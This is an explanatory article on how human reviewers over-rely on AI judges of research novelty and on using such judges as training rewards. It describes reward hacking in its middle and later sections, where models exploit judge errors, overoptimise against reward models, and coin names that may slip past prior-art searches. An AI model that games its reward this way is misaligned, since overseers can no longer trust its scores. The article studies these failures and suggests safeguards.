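Anchoring occurs when a number or verdict that people see before forming their own pulls their judgement towards it, whether it came from a person or a machine. For example, a reviewer who would have given an idea a 5 may see an AI judge's 8, adjust it downwards and settle on 7.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, including missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. To separate this from ordinary anchoring, an experiment can show people the same score and vary only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design with education experts, who reviewed student work alongside a deliberately wrong score labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The study also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

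*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study that tested radiologists on 60 mammograms, including 14 on which an AI system had missed a finding and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. When the AI had missed a finding, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of true cases they detected) than those who used it. Someone reviewing a work's novelty may similarly stop looking for precedents if an AI system reports finding none.

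People can also make mistakes by counting the same evidence twice. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people treated an AI's assessment and their own as independent, although both were based partly on the same information. They became more accurate when the AI's confidence was high and less accurate when it was low.

In novelty checking, the AI judge and the human reviewer often read the same search results. Suppose an idea is as likely to be new as old, and a search that finds nothing raises the odds that it is new to three to one. The judge reports a probability of 75%. The reviewer reads the same results, also arrives at 75%, and takes the judge's figure as confirmation. If she multiplies the odds as though there had been two searches, she gets nine to one, or 90%, although the evidence supports only 75%.

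A more reliable AI judge can make its human reviewers less attentive. When only one approval in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to check about a hundred approved ideas to find one mistake. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research arguing that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as a system becomes more reliable. An organisation may then reasonably accept some errors, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

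Some people would rather not know why a machine reached its verdict. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and assessed real $10,000 loan applications. They often declined to see why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. They declined more often when their bonus depended on repayment. A reviewer who has a quota of ideas to clear might have a similar reason not to open the AI judge's list of related papers.

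### Making sign-off more independent

Reviewers can record their own verdict before seeing the machine's. Several MIT Solve staff suggested this in interviews after Lane and colleagues' experiment, which did not test it. Lane and colleagues expect it to help most with matters of opinion, but to take more time and effort per entry. It would prevent the machine's score from influencing a reviewer's first verdict, though the score could still influence the final one.

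Recording reviewers' verdicts before they see the machine's would also make its influence measurable. Suppose a reviewer changes 20 of 100 verdicts after seeing the machine's, and a later check finds that 12 changes corrected a mistake and eight introduced one. The machine's influence produced a net gain of four correct verdicts per hundred. The final verdicts alone would show only that the reviewer and the machine usually agreed.

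Chan proposes training and incentives so that employees review, document and reflect on an AI's explanations. If only people who disagree with the AI have to give written reasons, approval becomes the easy choice, so a fair rule would require reasons for both approval and disagreement.

In Lane and colleagues' experiment, screeners had to give a reason only when they rejected an entry, by naming the criterion it failed. Every condition had this rule, so the experiment cannot show its effect, but it does show that recorded reasons may follow the machine's. When GPT-4 had rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, screeners working alone rejected it for that kind of reason in about one in nine decisions. The share was about a third when screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and over two-fifths when they also saw its written reasons. A form would have recorded all of these reasons as the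 screener's own. For novelty, a more demanding form could require reviewers to name the closest earlier paper and state exactly how the new work differs from it, before they see the papers that the AI judge found.

**Seeding known cases.** An organisation can mix cases with known answers into its reviewers' work and count how many wrong machine verdicts they catch. The mammogram study and the experiment by Goulas and colleagues both used known errors in this way. They show that oversight can be measured, but not that regular seeding keeps reviewers alert. Okoone recommends seeding to companies as a routine check.

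Old ideas are easy to seed, because a researcher can disguise published papers as proposals, as Gupta and Pruthi did. New ideas are harder to seed, because nobody can be certain that an idea has no precedent, but they are needed to measure how many good ideas a reviewer overturns. The sample also needs to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 disguised papers has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 86%. The result may not carry over to ordinary work if the disguised papers are easier to recognise than the judge's real mistakes.

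To audit approvals, new reviewers can judge a random sample of approved ideas without seeing the earlier verdicts. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose something similar for scientific reviewing. Someone else would check that a reviewer's judgement is clear and supported by evidence before it could influence a decision. They would also keep on record any poorly supported reviews that had affected a decision. They class novelty as a criterion with no reliable correct answer at the time of review, so the check covers the support for a judgement rather than its truth. They argue for this procedure but do not test it in the paper.

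In the worked example, a random sample of 30 approvals would include about 21 old ideas if the slightly selective reviewer had signed them off, and about 15 if the highly selective reviewer had. Accurate auditors would often notice this difference, but a few hurried experts might not, because experts agree poorly about novelty. Rejections take more work to audit. Only ten of the judge's 640 rejected ideas were novel, so a random sample of 50 would have only a slightly better than even chance of including any.

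Lane and colleagues tested the effect of withholding a machine's reasons by comparing bare recommendations with recommendations that included reasons. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that withholding reasons is the cleanest choice for screening. That advice needs an exception when a novelty judgement relies on evidence. If an AI judge rejects an idea because of a 2015 paper, the reviewer should see the paper, because reading it can prove the judge wrong. A fluent paragraph about why an idea seems original gives the reviewer nothing comparable to check, and models can give reasons much like those of human reviewers while choosing the wrong score.

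De Freitas and colleagues also suggest having a model write the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it, to offset the scorers' caution about unfamiliar proposals. This would probably raise pass rates, so a trial would have to check whether more of the extra ideas that passed were good than bad.

### Separate verdicts on novelty and feasibility

When an AI judge gives only an overall recommendation, a reviewer can't tell whether it rejected an idea for being old or for being difficult to carry out. *Zooming In or Panning Out?*, a research project on AI recommendations, treats novelty and feasibility separately and compares showing them together with showing them one after the other.

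The order in which people assess feasibility and novelty may affect which ideas they select. De Freitas and colleagues cite work by Grumbach, Lane and von Krogh in which assessing feasibility first led people to select ideas that were more innovative on average but varied less. Assessing novelty first had the opposite effect.

A funder that needs one outstanding idea might prefer more variation. Suppose feasibility-first selection gives ideas an average score of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, while novelty-first selection gives an average of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten ideas would average about 6.7 under feasibility-first selection and 7.0 under novelty-first selection. A funder that needs all ten projects to do reasonably well would choose feasibility-first selection.

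### Sign-off at funders

MIT Solve began using a screening tool after the experiment. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool estimates how likely an application is to advance and labels it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". These labels can direct people's time to the uncertain cases, but if people reviewed only those, nobody would catch the tool's confident mistakes, as with a panel's unanimous verdicts.

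MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the programme received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. An AI tool halved that time and, according to MIT Solve, maintained the quality of evaluation. MIT Solve also says that AI help brought people's decisions, especially novices', closer to experts', but warns that persuasive reasons from the AI may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

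By those figures, manual screening took about four minutes per application. That may be enough time to check that an application is complete and has a prototype, but not to search much for earlier work. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on a short research proposal. The time saved on MIT Solve's checks is therefore a poor guide to how much time could be saved on a novelty review.

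In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs, a funder that receives over 70 letters of interest a year, describes testing AI on its own applications. It found that AI could support decisions on par with those of human reviewers, at a tenth of the cost and four months earlier in the process.

Matching a single reviewer can be a low standard, because single grant reviews are so unreliable. If people signed off the tool's verdicts, the funder would also need to know how many of the tool's mistakes those people caught and how many of its good decisions they overturned. Results could be good for overall merit but poor for novelty, so a funder that wants original work would have to count those errors separately for novelty.

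## Novelty judgements as a training reward

When a researcher uses a judge's scores to select candidate ideas, each score affects one decision. Developers can also use the scores to train the model that writes the candidates, so that its later ideas score higher. Training then passes the judge's mistakes on to the model along with its correct judgements.

### The loop

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one request and a judge scores them. A program adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely, the model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. GRPO, a common method, bases each adjustment on how an answer compares with the others in its group:

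$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If seven proposals score 3 and an eighth scores 4, the eighth becomes more likely. It makes no difference whether the extra point came from a better idea or from a phrase that the judge overrates. Researchers speak of reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting such errors instead of doing better work.

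Suppose 1% of a model's proposals contain an invented technical term, and the judge gives those proposals an undeserved extra point. In a test on 1,000 proposals before training, the error would affect only ten and hardly change the judge's agreement with experts. If each round of training doubled the odds of such a term, 91% of proposals would contain one after ten rounds. The judge would not have changed, but its agreement with experts would have been measured on proposals of a kind the model now rarely writes. Best-of-N selection also favours the judge's errors, but the errors don't accumulate because each batch comes from the same model.

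The most accurate measure in a test can be a poor reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's critiques by their similarity to people's. In a test on 49 examples, the most accurate measure of similarity (94%) was the share of people's points that a critique covered. The researchers chose a different measure for training, partly because the most accurate one tended to cause reward hacking. A critique can cover more points just by listing more faults, including trivial ones.

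### How far a model can optimise against a judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with reward models, which are networks that score answers. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language model's answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

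Two formulas fit the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{training}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output has moved from the original model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In training, the score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

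Best-of-$n$ selection moves the output only a limited distance from the original model's. Choosing from 1,000 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. Training can go much further, because each step starts where the last one ended. Going further isn't always worse, since training reached a higher peak than best-of-$n$ in these experiments, but it is hard to know when to stop.

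Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to true quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. The usual calculation for best-of-N assumes this, so it predicts only diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues point out that an actual decline requires another kind of error, such as high scores for unusual answers that the reward model has never learned to judge.

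*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the training formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias can leave others that training can exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, it is at most

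$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The relationship fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. More data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%.

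The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect the quality the developer wants. If a developer uses a language model to compare ideas for novelty, and that model overrates ideas that use technical terms, more comparisons will only train the reward model to reproduce that bias more exactly.

### Night Science

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) used the loop to train models to write research proposals. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses.

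The researchers started with two open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. Each model received the title of a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and could take up to five actions. For each action, it could search the arXiv archive, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption (a "spark"), write or stop. For the first three, it also chose a creativity level from 1 to 5. A level 1 search used terms from the title, while a level 5 search looked in distant fields. The researchers used 4,414 grants for training and 491 for testing.

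To calculate the reward, a program split each proposal into separate ideas, and GPT-4.1 scored each idea from 1 to 5 for precedence (distance from earlier work), feasibility and relevance. The program averaged the precedence scores and the relevance scores separately across ideas, but used the lowest feasibility score because one impractical phase can ruin a project. The reward was the unweighted average of the three results. Training ran for 170 steps, with 32 titles per step and eight proposals per title, so GPT-4.1 evaluated about 43,500 proposals.

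Two other models compared each test proposal with a reference proposal for the same grant. SciJudge-30B, trained to predict which of two papers will get more citations, chose the proposal with the greater likely impact, and GPT-5.1 chose the more original one. The actual grant proposals aren't public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible version of each as the reference, using the grant's abstract, its outcomes report and papers that probably came out of it.

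| Model | Chosen over the reference for impact | Chosen for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with creativity levels, untrained | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the same actions but no levels | 24.9% | 46.6% |
| AI Night-Scientist 8B | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| AI Night-Scientist 14B | 33.2% | 68.7% |

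The larger trained model gained 32.0 percentage points on impact and 66.2 on originality over its untrained version. Training accounts for most of the gain, and creativity levels add about ten points of originality. The smaller model's proposals also covered a wider range of research approaches, equivalent to 6.6 of seven categories instead of 5.2.

The training and test judges were only partly independent. They were different models, but both came from OpenAI and used much the same criteria. The reward favoured ideas that open "genuinely new technical directions" over combinations of familiar parts, and GPT-5.1 was instructed to do the same. A model trained on this reward could learn to make proposals look original by those criteria and so score well with both judges. SciJudge is a stronger check because it predicts impact, which was not part of the reward, although general polish could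 raise that score too.

GPT-5.1 also wrote the references, which could have biased it in their favour. It could also have been biased against them, because it was given the closest arXiv paper to each proposal and had to mark down a proposal that resembled it. The references drew on papers from the funded projects, so a search could return one of those papers and make the reference look unoriginal. The description of the search includes no rule to exclude them. Direct comparisons between models avoid this second problem. In those comparisons, GPT-5.1 preferred the trained 8B model's proposals to GPT-4.1's in 87% of cases.

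Kargupta and colleagues tested novelty against the literature using only one retrieved paper per idea, which GPT-4.1 compared with the idea in training and GPT-5.1 compared with the proposal in the test. In Liu and Zhai's collection of disputed submissions, checking only the top result would have missed most of the precedents. Training could also reward ideas whose precedents the search misses. The program searched for each idea's key phrase, so an invented name for an old method would tend to retrieve a less relevant paper and receive a higher precedence score. The trained models did coin names, such as "Agentify" and "Progressive Content Enactors", though this doesn't prove that they learned to evade the search. Renaming the parts of some old ideas and scoring them again would show whether the reward is vulnerable to invented names.

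"Progressive Content Enactors" came from a version with an additional reward for the intermediate steps. This version scored higher for originality (61.6%) but lower for impact (26.2%). The proposal was to plant errors in video lectures for students to find, and the researchers considered it the most novel of four they compared. It also reported a large improvement in retention, but nobody could verify the figures.

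Two annotators checked the model judges' verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 12 of 15 shared comparisons for impact and 13 of 15 for originality. They agreed with the model judges on 76.7% of verdicts for impact (46 of 60) and a reported 72.4% for originality. The originality figure doesn't match its printed count of 43 of 60, which is 71.7%, though 42 of 58 would give 72.4%. This discrepancy is much smaller than the sampling error, since 43 of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 82%.

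A larger weakness is that the check pooled proposals from three models, only one of which had been trained. GPT-5.1 nearly always preferred the reference to the untrained models' proposals, and people may have found those cases easy too. If each model supplied 20 of the 60 verdicts, the 43 agreements could consist of 36 out of 40 on the untrained models' proposals and only 7 out of 20 on the trained model's. The study does not report how often people preferred the trained model's proposals. It provides strong evidence that training led GPT-5.1 to judge the proposals more original, but only weak evidence that experts would agree.

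### Rewarding surprise

A computed reward uses a formula instead of a judge's opinion. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues used one in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) to keep a model from settling into a single way of solving problems. They trained the model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved its results, but the model made fewer tentative guesses (0.6 per solution, down from 2.0) and abandoned failed approaches less often.

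Their bonus measures how much a solution surprises a frozen reference model, a copy saved before reinforcement learning. The reference model assigns a probability to each token, and the token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. A program averages the 100 most surprising tokens to get $s$, and calculates

$$z=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},-2,2\right),\qquad R=R_{\text{base}}+\alpha z,$$

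with $\alpha=0.1$. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the correct solutions to the same puzzle, and only correct solutions receive the second term. Suppose three correct solutions have surprise values of 4, 5 and 6, and a base reward of 1. Their rewards become 0.88, 1 and 1.12. A wrong solution with a surprise of 9 gets nothing extra. Clipping keeps the bonus between −0.2 and 0.2, and freezing the reference model keeps the standard from shifting as training continues.

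With the bonus, the model solved 36% of the hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29% without it. Its success rate on single attempts hardly changed (3.2% against 2.8%). The gain in problems solved is uncertain because the test had only 100 problems. Each version solved some that the other missed, 16 with the bonus and nine without it, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also reported results from the training step that did best on mathematics, which may exaggerate the bonus's benefit. On one of the training puzzles, accuracy was much lower with the bonus (46.0% against 79.5%).

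The bonus measures at most what is unusual for one model, not what is new to the literature. Odd notation, a rare name or a clumsy sentence can raise a solution's surprise under the reference model, while a new idea in plain words may not. An old method will also raise it if the method rarely appeared in the model's training data. Standardising magnifies small differences, so if all the correct solutions use the same method, their $z$ values are still spread out and the bonus goes to unusual wording.

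### Rewarding difference from other answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compared each answer with the others in its group instead of with a fixed model. This is closer to how creativity researchers define originality. One of their measures is the average difference in wording. The other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with two unique formulas out of five scores 0.4. Their reward is

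$$r'=r+\lambda\,\text{clip}(b,0,c)\,I,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the diversity score, and $c$ caps it. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during training. The indicator $I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes the bonus conditional.

Giving the bonus only to correct answers matters more than capping it, because wrong answers then can't be rewarded for being unusual. When the researchers gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers became very long and test accuracy fell sharply. Longer answers gave the model more room to differ. A length penalty stopped answers from growing, but accuracy stayed poor.

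Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged. By their formula, though, the bonus for a complete answer depends on its diversity, so the more unusual of two correct answers gets a larger bonus. The method avoids rewarding unusual wrong answers because it gives the bonus only to correct ones, not because of the proof. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 42.3% to 43.1%, depending on the diversity measure, compared with 41.8% for the best competing exploration method.

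Both bonuses rely on a program that checks the answer. A research proposal has no answer to check, so a developer who copied the design would need another judge to decide which proposals are sound enough for a bonus. The model could then learn to exploit that judge instead.

### Rewards learned from people

Developers can also train a reward model on people's choices. Wang and colleagues trained judges on 164,000 pairs of answers and tested them on several benchmarks, including LitBench, where a judge has to pick the piece of creative writing that people preferred.

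| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 54.2% |
| 7B model after training | 65.8% |
| 32B model before training | 62.1% |
| 32B model after training | 74.9% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 76.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 76.3% |

Training helped both models, but the larger one only approached prompted commercial models. Training also rewarded the judges for critiques that matched people's. This reward made little difference for creative writing, where the 7B model reached 65.4% without it. People may also prefer a story for its style or ending, so a reward based on their choices would not necessarily favour original stories.

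A judge can choose correctly for the wrong reason. On general requests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The study counted a critique as flawed if it did not match a person's main points, so some of these critiques may have been valid on other grounds. Still, a judge that relies on the wrong reason may fail once training changes the writing.

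SciJudge, the impact judge from the Night Science study, is a comparable scorer for research. Its predictions are 82.7% accurate on average, but it was trained on citations instead of ratings of originality.

### Safeguards

A developer can keep one judge out of training and use it only to test the results. Wang and colleagues trained one chat model with their new judge as the reward and compared it with a model trained with an ordinary judge. Four outside models judged the answers, and all four preferred the new model's, but its lead ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points. With only one outside judge, the reported lead could have been either figure, depending on which judge the researchers used. Even several judges can make the same mistake, and a judge that helps to choose the final version is no longer independent.

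Collecting new human ratings during training would show whether the judge still agrees with people about what the model now writes. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a person's. Its accuracy declined as training went on when they froze it, but not when they kept updating it with the latest critiques. They could reuse existing human critiques for these updates because the requests stayed the same. A novelty rating applies only to the idea that was rated, so updating a novelty judge would require new ratings.

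Expert ratings take a lot of time. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study spent an average of 32 minutes on each proposal. At that rate, 100 comparisons between proposals from an old and a new version of a model would take over 100 hours. If experts preferred the new version's proposal in 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would still run from 50% to 69%.

A prior-art check can be used to withhold reward from ideas with a known precedent. None of these training studies tested this, and ClaimNov's high success rate came from a test that supplied the source papers. The check would also catch a smaller share of old ideas as training progressed. Suppose half of a model's old ideas use familiar terms and half use new ones, and the check catches 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second. At first it catches 65% of old ideas. As training makes old ideas in familiar terms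 rarer, the rate falls towards 40%, even though the check hasn't changed. Developers would need to keep testing it on the model's latest proposals.

With separate scores for novelty and soundness, a developer can prevent one from making up for the other. In Night Science, however, a proposal that scores 5 for precedence, 2 for feasibility and 5 for relevance earns the same reward as one with three 4s. A developer could instead count precedence only when feasibility scores at least 3. The best evidence for such a rule is Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the diversity bonus did harm unless it was given only for correct answers.

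Many developers also penalize the model for moving far from its original version. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their experimental settings. More directly, developers can have people compare the current version with an earlier one at regular intervals, and stop training when the judge's scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the newer version. Because human ratings are noisy, they will often reveal the problem late, so developers should save earlier versions to return to.

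The best point to stop training also depends on the measure. With Maniparambil and colleagues' bonus, the model did best on puzzles after 10 steps and on mathematics after 15. Ratings of overall quality and of novelty could also peak at different steps.
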